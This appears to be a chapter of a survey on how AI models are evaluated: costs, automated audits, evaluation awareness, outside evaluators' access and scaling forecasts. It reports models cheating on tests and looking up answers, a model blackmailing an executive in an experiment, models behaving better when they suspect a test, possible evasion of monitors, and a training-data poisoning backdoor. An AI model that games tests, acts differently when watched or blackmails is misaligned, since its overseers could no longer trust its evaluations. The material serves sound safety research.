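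Removing an idea from a model's train of thought is hard because the model often writes it again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues had to keep resampling until the idea stayed out. Plans were the hardest to remove, and removing them had large effects. The researchers also found that sentences written by an experimenter and pasted into the reasoning had small and unstable effects compared with alternatives the model had produced itself, which casts doubt on earlier studies that relied on pasted text. With human subjects, researchers can ask why they did something, but can't return them to the moment before a thought occurred to them and let them decide again without it.

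OpenAI also branches from real conversations. The method in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* starts with conversations from a recent deployment, stripped of identifying details. It keeps the opening of each one, which may run to several turns, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. The forecasts of rare behaviour in the last section required test requests and real requests to come from the same source, and this method meets that requirement at least until people change how they use the models.

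Each branch covers only one reply, because nobody knows what the user would have written back to a different one. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* compares this method with conventional tests and describes it as representative only of risks above a certain frequency in current traffic. Conventional tests can target behaviour that almost never occurs in use, but they take much more manual work. Someone has to build the prompts and settings for each test, whereas the replay system needs building only once.

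### What parallel runs cost

Kapoor and colleagues also measured how much running tests in parallel speeds up ordinary testing. They made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. A single benchmark can take weeks if the runs go one after another. Their system cuts this to hours by renting hundreds of virtual machines and giving each one a task. Setting up a benchmark used to take as much as a week of someone's work. Running more copies would not have shortened the setup, but a common interface for all nine benchmarks cut it to hours.

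Fast runs can still produce unusable results. After spending a significant sum on one customer-service benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that the harness had leaked test data to the agent, and they had to discard the results. On other benchmarks, some agents had looked up the answers online. The researchers found both problems after the runs were scored, by using a language model to search the logs.

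In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their main agent did 361 tasks ten times each. At an average of 891 seconds per task, the 3,610 runs would take 37 days one after another. On four host machines they took about 16 hours, so about 56 were running at once on average. A simpler harness had also saved time, as the previous version needed 2,367 seconds per task.

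The agent succeeded in 62.6% of runs, and it often passed a task on one attempt and failed it on another. When another model compared the ten attempts at each task and picked one, the success rate rose to 69.9%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues describe this choice as the bottleneck, because identifying the right attempt is harder than producing ten.

Money limits how often a team can repeat these experiments. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected the cost of running three recent models once through five benchmarks with the same agent software.

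| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 500 | $715 | $760 | $935 |
| SWT-bench (writing tests for software) | 500 | $735 | $460 | $810 |
| Commit0 (writing whole software libraries) | 54 | $674 | $300 | $64 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $1,305 | $122 | $297 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (repairs that involve images) | 517 | $2,270 | $1,453 | $641 |

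Testing 30 versions of an agent on the first benchmark alone would cost more than $20,000. This is a negligible expense for a large AI company but a constraint on universities and small firms.

### Shorter and smaller tests

Shi and colleagues save money with EarlyEval, a system that stops runs whose outcome is already clear. In one run of 45 steps, an agent fixed the bug at step 23 and spent the rest checking its work. EarlyEval uses two small statistical models, one trained to predict success and the other failure, from records of more than 21,000 runs by earlier agents. After every step of a new run, each model estimates the probability of the outcome it was trained to predict. As soon as either probability passes a set threshold, the system stops the run and records the predicted result.

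On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs early and saved 26% of the steps, with 95% of its predictions correct. Agents' measured success rates moved by 1.1 percentage points on average, and the ranking of 16 agents hardly changed. On the other two benchmarks Shi and colleagues tried, it saved 13% and 25% of steps. The method is accurate enough for choosing between two quite different agents, but a developer looking for a one-point drop after a small change would mostly be measuring the predictor's mistakes. It also suits tests of ability better than tests of safety, because stopping a run once the agent has fixed the bug would miss any harm it does later, such as deleting the wrong folder.

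Testers can also drop tasks that repeat one another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *A2Eval* for models that interpret images for robots. Testing one such model on ten benchmarks took more than 3,200 processor-hours, but many of the questions were near-duplicates, and 43% were about spatial relations. They had language models sort 24,519 questions by which of eight abilities they tested, then grouped similar questions within each ability and kept one from each group, up to 500 per ability. Testing with the remaining 3,781 questions was 4.6 times faster and took 77% less computation.

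The short test ranked 13 models in nearly the same order as the full one, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean an identical order). Zhang and colleagues also report that the short test agreed more closely with human rankings, at 0.85 against 0.83 for the full test, but with 13 models that difference means little. For ranking models, the removed questions were evidently mostly repetition. However, keeping the most typical question in each group discards the unusual ones, which are the most likely to reveal a rare failure.

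Some of the delay in testing an agent comes from its environment rather than the model being tested. In *AgentCE-Bench*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that the environment took up 34% of the testing time on WebArena, a benchmark that imitates websites, and 41% on TAU2-Bench, where a second language model plays the customer. Even if that customer answered instantly, TAU2-Bench would run only 1.7 times faster.

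Yang and colleagues' own benchmark replaces the websites and customers with stored files. An agent looks up facts in these files to fill the gaps in a timetable, meal plan or similar schedule. Even so, 12 of the 13 models each took between 2 and about 10 hours to run through the 324 tasks on a machine with eight high-end chips. The agent also never has to deal with an angry customer, so its score is a poor guide to how it will treat customers.

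### Automated auditing

A person can take longer to invent a test scenario than a thousand instances take to run it. In an automated audit, one language model, the auditor, invents the scenario and acts it out with the target, the model under test. Another model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it.

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing AI models in simulated situations. A researcher writes a short instruction, for example to find out whether the target model will help an employer hide a fraud. An auditor model writes the target's system prompt, invents tools for it, sends it messages as if from a user, and makes up what the tools return, so the fraud, the company and the bank records exist only as text. If the target refuses or writes that the situation looks like a test, the auditor can return the conversation to an earlier point and try another approach.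 A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other behaviours.

In its first study with Petri, Anthropic used 111 such instructions on 14 models and scored the transcripts on 36 scales. Some models reported their employers even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as pouring clean water into the sea. That suggests the models were responding more to the appearance of wrongdoing than to any harm.

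Petri's auditor can go back and try again, which makes Petri good at finding what a model can be led to do. But it is bad at measuring how often this happens, because a transcript in which the target misbehaves may be the auditor's fifth attempt. Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, is meant to measure frequency. A researcher describes one behaviour, and the tool determines what would count as an example, generates many varied scenarios, runs them and scores the results. Anthropic used it to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, with 100 scenarios for each behaviour and three repetitions. The work took a few days.

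Anthropic tested Bloom in two ways. First, it made ten versions of a model, each with a deliberate quirk, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from the ordinary model. Second, Anthropic had people score 40 transcripts and compared their scores with those of 11 possible judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.75. The choice of judge therefore matters, although 40 transcripts is a small sample. A high rank correlation shows only that the judge and the people put transcripts in a similar order, so they could still disagree about which ones are bad enough to delay a release.

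### The same input can give different outputs

Exact replay often fails even with the randomness turned off, so that a model always picks the most probable next word. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab report asking a large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times on this setting. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

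The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, if it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but when the two most likely next words are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text can then differ too.

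He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. A developer who needs to reproduce one particular failure may accept the slowdown. Exact reproducibility hardly matters for most of the experiments described here, because they compare rates over many runs and use random choices on purpose.

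A more basic worry for outside testers is whether they are still testing the same model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change the weights behind a model's name without notice. Services that route requests to several providers may also supply versions with different numerical precision under one name. Testers who download open weights avoid this problem. With a closed model, they have to trust the provider or periodically repeat some old tests to see whether the results have changed.

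### Surroundings that testers cannot restore

A tester can restore the files and programs in a sandbox, but much of what agents deal with lies outside it. The desktop benchmark that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used has 369 tasks, but like other researchers, they left out eight because these need a Google Drive account, which the sandbox didn't have. Online Mind2Web, one of the benchmarks on Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard, sends agents to live websites, which their owners can redesign between runs. Kapoor and colleagues also had to repair several agents after OpenAI removed an option from the interface to two of its models.

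When testers can't use the real environment, they usually build an imitation. WebArena uses copies of websites that stay the same for every run, and Petri's auditor can invent a whole company in seconds. Imitations are fine for comparing two models, since both face the same one. But an invented company may have only a handful of emails, no history and a crisis on the first morning, and a capable model can notice these signs that it isn't real.

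### Models that recognise tests

A restarted instance remembers nothing of earlier runs, but it can work out from the scenario that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that during one large reinforcement-learning run, the share of cases in which the model showed this awareness rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. A group called Neo Research also found it in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

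A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so Anthropic also examines activity inside the network. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading this activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts the score was 6 or more, meaning that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) takes these figures from Anthropic's report on the model and objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed, or even in which direction.

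Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they think someone is watching. In a variant of the blackmail experiment, Lynch and colleagues sorted the runs of Claude Opus 4 by what the model wrote about its situation. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This is a correlation, and whatever made some runs look real to the model may also have made blackmail look more useful.

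Intervening on the model gives better evidence. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report in which researchers suppressed an internal signal associated with tests. Misaligned behaviour in the automated audits rose moderately, to above the normal rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but below that for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing random signals had a much smaller effect. The ordinary audit therefore probably made the model look somewhat better than it was.

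Telling the model that it is in a test takes less work. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat and added one line at the top of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and this comparison covers one task. On a different task, whose scoring had unintended flaws, Fable 5.2 cheated anyway.

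OpenAI's results point the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined how agents on long tasks respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. It compared their success rates in safety tests with those in comparable decisions during real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large one. The correct purpose and a false one moved the success rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For instance, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might bypass a restriction that it would respect in real use.

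These findings conflict less than they seem to. peralice's added line mentions a test, but it also reveals that the test is about behaviour, which comes close to stating its purpose. If the effect of awareness depends on what the model guesses the testers want, awareness can make a score too good or too bad, and a tester can't correct for it by always assuming that the real behaviour is worse.

Testers have several ways to deal with models that recognise tests. An auditor can replace a suspicious-looking scenario with a more plausible one, although a model that has stopped mentioning tests may still recognise them. Hsu and Arnesen have started to track the gap between tests and real use directly, which requires data from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal deployment, replayed conversations and adversarial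 auditing, on the grounds that each method has its own blind spots.

Replay seems to help most with the problem of models recognising tests, because the openings of the conversations are real. According to OpenAI's comparison of methods, it significantly reduces evaluation awareness. But testers can replay only situations that have already come up. They have to make up new ones, such as an agent's first chance to copy its own weights to another company's servers, and models are best at recognising made-up situations.

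## How long evaluations take in practice

Testers need time to invent new situations, and in most careful evaluations the human work takes longer than the runs. METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI companies are on course to lose control of their agents, has published the most detailed account of how evaluation time is spent. It is best known for estimating models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task.

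### One day of runs in a two-week process

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work needed to estimate a model's time horizon. Staff first have to get the model working. If it is unreleased, they set up access controls and debug an interface that may behave in unfamiliar ways. If its weights are public, they look for a company that runs it correctly and keeps no copy of the data, because METR's tasks are private.

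The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness that suits it and fix failures unrelated to its ability. For instance, a model might fail every task because the harness can't parse the model's command format.

The main test begins only after that. METR runs the model six times on each task, or about 1,000 runs in all, which should take about a day. But METR has to restart some of the runs because the testing infrastructure fails or a task turns out to be faulty.

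After the runs finish, METR checks whether the model had a large enough token budget and whether it cheated. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff look for more by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to score them before the final analysis.

In May 2026, METR reported that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. By its figures, even instant runs would save only one day out of 7 to 14, because preparing the test and interpreting the results take most of the time. METR was trying to make the process faster.

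Results can take longer than that to appear. METR added a figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 one day after the model's launch, but took 15 days for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25 for Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026 it still had none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. Some of this delay is queueing, because METR has limited staff and doesn't try to cover every release. It also takes no payment from developers for evaluations, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies provide access and free use of their models. Mistakes add to the work too, and in March 2026 METR corrected an analysis error that had affected its published measurements.

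### Writing tasks and timing experts

METR can reuse its tasks for each new model, but only until models can do nearly all of them. The reason lies in how it calculates the time horizon. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. To estimate *h*, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. If the model completes almost everything, METR can conclude only that *h* is large.

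METR was already close to this point in January 2026. It had just enlarged its task set but acknowledged that relatively few of the tasks were beyond the latest models (METR, 2026). By May it warned that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

Running the old tasks more times would not have made the estimate much more precise. That requires more tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for about two thirds of these tasks, the second to sixth runs repeated the result of the first. METR says it does not publish the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time because measuring it would also take many more tasks, and the result would be very sensitive to any broken ones.

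A new task has to be self-contained, and a program must be able to check whether the agent succeeded. METR also has to find out how long the task takes a person. For most tasks, it hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish in 4, 8 and 16 hours, the task counts as ∛(4 × 8 × 16) = 8 hours long. When it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who tried the task to check its quality.

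Timing human experts gets expensive as tasks grow longer. If METR wanted three successful attempts at each of 50 new 40-hour tasks, it would need 6,000 hours of expert work, or about three years for one person, not counting failed attempts. METR could hire many experts at once, but it would have to find and pay them, and each attempt would still take a working week. A commenter in the forum discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* writes that an incomplete set of these human times took "several researcher-years". The comment is weak evidence by itself, but the arithmetic makes it plausible.

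Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the human comparison can take a week when the agent's run takes a day. Each time the agent's time horizon doubles, tasks near that horizon take human experts twice as long.

METR has tried giving some of this work to models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its tests of public models from November 2026, which included longer and more open-ended tasks than before. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.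 Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the agent leaderboard described earlier, told the magazine that this did not surprise him.

Models may still help in writing tests despite this result. A design that METR would reject might save a researcher some time as a first draft, and auditing tools such as Petri already have models invent short scenarios about fraud or blackmail. Those scenarios need only plausible text, whereas a week-long research task needs working software, a grader that can't be fooled and good reason to believe that success on the task is meaningful.

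### Tests with human participants

Some questions about a model concern the people who use it, such as how much faster researchers work with a new model than with an old one. This matters because AI companies use their own models to develop the next ones. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study on this question. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and eight hours of active work to make a program for fine-tuning models run faster.

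Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to achieve what others did in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. METR can start a thousand copies of Fable 5 in minutes, but each result in this study takes a researcher's working day. By the time METR published the pilot on 30 November, Fable 5 was at least one version out of date.

### Reading what an agent did

People also have to read what agents did in their runs, and the amount to read is growing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a tool to help with this. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the tool on a single run of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7. The agent received a research question from an unpublished machine learning paper and had to run the experiments and write its own paper. It delegated work to other agents 79 times. Together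 they generated 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the delegated work.

A token is about three quarters of an English word, so this comes to nearly 10 million words. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need 650 hours to read them, or about 16 working weeks. The lead agent's share would take nearly two weeks. Nobody reads a transcript like this in full, so evaluators have to choose which parts to look at.

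A polished paper can hide invented data, false citations or a basic misunderstanding, so reading only the finished paper is quick but unreliable. A single score also leaves out the strategies an agent abandoned and any attempts to game the test. Pilditch and colleagues call the shortage of qualified readers a human attention bottleneck. Reviewers' time can't keep up with the length of the transcripts, and new models arrive more often, which leaves less time for each.

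Transect shows the run as a timeline with one point for each of the agent's outputs. Simple programs extract what the log records directly, such as token use and messages from the human operator. Language models then divide the run into phases and label each one, using categories the evaluators defined beforehand. Every label links to the passage it describes, so a reviewer can scan the whole run and then check the parts that look odd. In the test run, the labels indicated that the agent spent most of its effort on practical operations and on writing up. They showed little sign of a sustained period of forming hypotheses, and a reader of the finished paper might not have noticed this.

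Transect's labels can be wrong. It can ask one model several times or compare the answers of several models, but Pilditch and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't make a label correct. Somebody still has to check the labels against an expert's judgement. A model's summary can even add to the work, because it is more text to check. Transect also doesn't make long runs less expensive, and their cost limits how often evaluators can repeat them. From one 13-million-token run, evaluators can learn how an agent went about its research that time, but not how often it would do the same.

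### How long outside evaluators have access

Outside evaluators usually do this work against a deadline, because the developer plans to release the model soon. Their access window is the time they have with the model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the windows that companies and evaluators have disclosed, mostly in system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain mistakes.

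Two later access periods come from METR's own reports. METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days (METR, 2026), and its report published three weeks later gives the same figure for Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). The last column of the table converts each period to weekdays, ignoring public holidays.

| Model | Release or report | Evaluator | Stated period | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
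| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most work done in one week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 10–15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work | 15 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks of work | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
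| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and most evaluation methods, according to miclchen. AEF-1, another 2025 standard, gives the same figure for substantially new systems.

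GPT-5 is the only model in the table that may have reached 20 days. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025 and sent OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, exactly 20 weekdays after METR received the first version, but it isn't clear that METR had access throughout. The first three rows predate the Code.

The table probably doesn't represent the whole industry, because many companies let outsiders test a model without disclosing for how long. It doesn't establish a trend either, since the evaluators and their tasks differ. Some earlier testing periods were much longer. Outside testers had versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, although these versions came from different stages of training. This is a common problem, because evaluators who start early get more time but may be testing a different model from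 the one the public will use.

Twenty business days would cover METR's usual process and leave at least two weeks to follow up anything odd, but three would be too few for even the fastest version of it. Windows on this scale are too short to design week-long tasks, recruit experts and time them on the tasks, so evaluators have to prepare their tests beforehand.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and hidden aims, received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. It concluded that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model without one on 5 February and disclosed this in the system card.

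### What short evaluations could establish

Most evaluators reach a conclusion in the time they have, but it may be weaker than they wanted. For Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) chose a minimal set of tests meant to give a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. It planned to run the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. If a model fails most of these tasks, the evaluator can put a limit on what it can do, but if it completes many of them, the evaluator gets a lower bound and learns little about how much more the model can do.

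Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had completed. METR could not set an upper bound, but it judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR had seen the model misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success. It also relied on the general trend in AI abilities and a small amount of information from Anthropic. METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the company.

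More time would have let METR study the failures more closely, but it would still have run out of hard tasks. With Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days and based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it, using its own tests as supporting evidence. Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and arranged an interview with a staff member. An outside evaluator that depends this heavily on the developer's figures can check whether they are consistent, but is much less likely to find something the developer missed.

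METR (2026) had another difficulty later in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. Cheating here means raising the score by exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
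|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheating run as a failure may underrate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it had tried, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding these runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that most influence the curve. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

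METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, but it based this instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. More runs of the same tasks would have produced more cheating. METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, or a way to find out what the model could do without cheating, and both take people time to develop.

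METR also needed OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the report, because it had received confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust oversight.

### Longer assessments inside the companies

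METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol also explains why testing a finished model from outside may not be enough. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving in fairly obvious ways, and METR took this as a sign that the monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. If a later model appeared to misbehave less, OpenAI might have fixed the problem, or the model might have learned to avoid the monitors. METR writes that an outsider can't tell which from ordinary pre-release testing, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

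METR had been moving towards that kind of access for some time. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole periodically, instead of one model at a time. Evaluators then don't have to finish their work between a model's final version and its launch. METR ran one such assessment in February and March 2026 and another from August to October.

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 using access to the model through an interface and some information from Anthropic. Its observations date from 23 September, and it published them 47 days later, on 9 November. By then it had finished a company-level study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on far more internal information, and it referred readers to that study for its broader view.

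More time and deeper access gave METR better evidence, but the public could check less of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and indicate which of them depended on redacted material. Researchers at both organisations remained quite unsure how to interpret the evidence.

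OpenAI began a similar programme on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with the outside groups Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, the groups can use unreleased checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. METR decides what to investigate within the agreed limits.

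Apollo planned to send six people for four months. That is about 85 weekdays, more than four times the period in the EU's Code and about 28 times what the UK institute had for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo's task is to assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward the model for working against its developers.
2. Strong tests and attempts to provoke such behaviour do not bring it out.
3. Models have not tried it during use inside the company.
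4. If a model reasoned its way to such an act, the developers could detect the reasoning.

Outsiders could hardly test these claims in a week. Testing the first requires records of how the company trained the model, and testing the third requires logs of what models did in the company's own work.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of groups but argues that it falls short of this promise. Apollo also considers the access too narrow. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, objects in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Transluce also said its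 access was not comparable to an employee's.

Meinke's objection applies to the first of the four claims, because nobody can show that training never rewarded a behaviour by examining only part of the training. OpenAI likewise could not have ruled out a reward for goblins by auditing a few datasets. Four months is long enough to study that part closely, but the problem could still be in the rest. For this reason, researchers at Nightingale expect that Apollo may be unable to reach a definite finding. When EconoTimes reported the dispute on 4 December, the pilot was less than three weeks old, and OpenAI could still widen the access.

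Apollo will publish two reports, which are to include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something only from conversations with employees, it must establish it independently or get formal confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

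## Small models, checkpoints and comparisons between generations

Outside evaluators usually get access to a new generation a week or two before its release, after the developer has spent months and a lot of money training it. Developers want to know much earlier what the training will produce, so they test a proxy for the finished model, such as a smaller model, an unfinished one, or one deliberately trained to have a fault. When the new generation is ready, they also have to work out how it differs from the last, which can be harder than testing either model alone.

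### Predicting a large model from small ones

A network's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text. The loss falls as developers spend more computation on training, and it usually follows a power law:

*L* = *E* + *a* / *C*^*b*

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the amount of computation. *E* is the part of the loss that training cannot remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Developers find *E*, *a* and *b* by training small models and fitting the curve to those models' losses.

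Suppose a team trains three small models, each with ten times the computation of the one before, and measures losses of 2.70, 2.40 and 2.19. The first step lowers the loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.21, which is 0.7 times as much. Under a power law, each tenfold step multiplies the removable part of the loss by the same factor, so that factor is 0.7 and *b* is about 0.155. The first step therefore removed 30% of the smallest model's removable loss, which was 1.00, and *E* is 1.70. The team would forecast a loss of 1.70 + 0.7⁴, or 1.94, for a model with 100 times the computation of the largest of the three.

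If the third loss had been 2.20 instead of 2.19, the same arithmetic would give a forecast of 1.98. An error of 0.01 in one measurement shifts the forecast by about 0.04, so real teams fit their curves to many more than three models.

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained more than 400 language models. They concluded that Gopher, the company's largest language model, was too big for the amount of text it had been trained on. They then used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with Gopher's 60%. A year later, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* reported that OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

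Users care about what a model can do, and its loss is a poor guide to that. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only about 0.06. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined existing data on how task scores change with scale and found a predictable trend on only 39% of the tasks. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as a different choice of data, could change the trend completely.

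Small models do better at the easier task of choosing between two options. For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 collections of text to see how well small models could predict which collection would produce the better large model. They ranked the collections by the results of models with 150 million weights. For any two collections, this ranking was correct about 80% of the time for models with a billion weights. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tried was more accurate with the same amount of computation. A developer can discard many bad ideas this way, but about one choice in five would be wrong, and the large models in the study were less than seven times the size of the small ones.

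Forecasts of safety properties have a shorter record. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, to make the models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. A developer who had tested only the smallest model and made the natural assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data would have overestimated the number of documents needed to attack the largest about twentyfold. The result may not hold for the largest commercial models, which are far bigger than any in the study, or for attacks with a subtler aim than gibberish.

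### Tests of unfinished models

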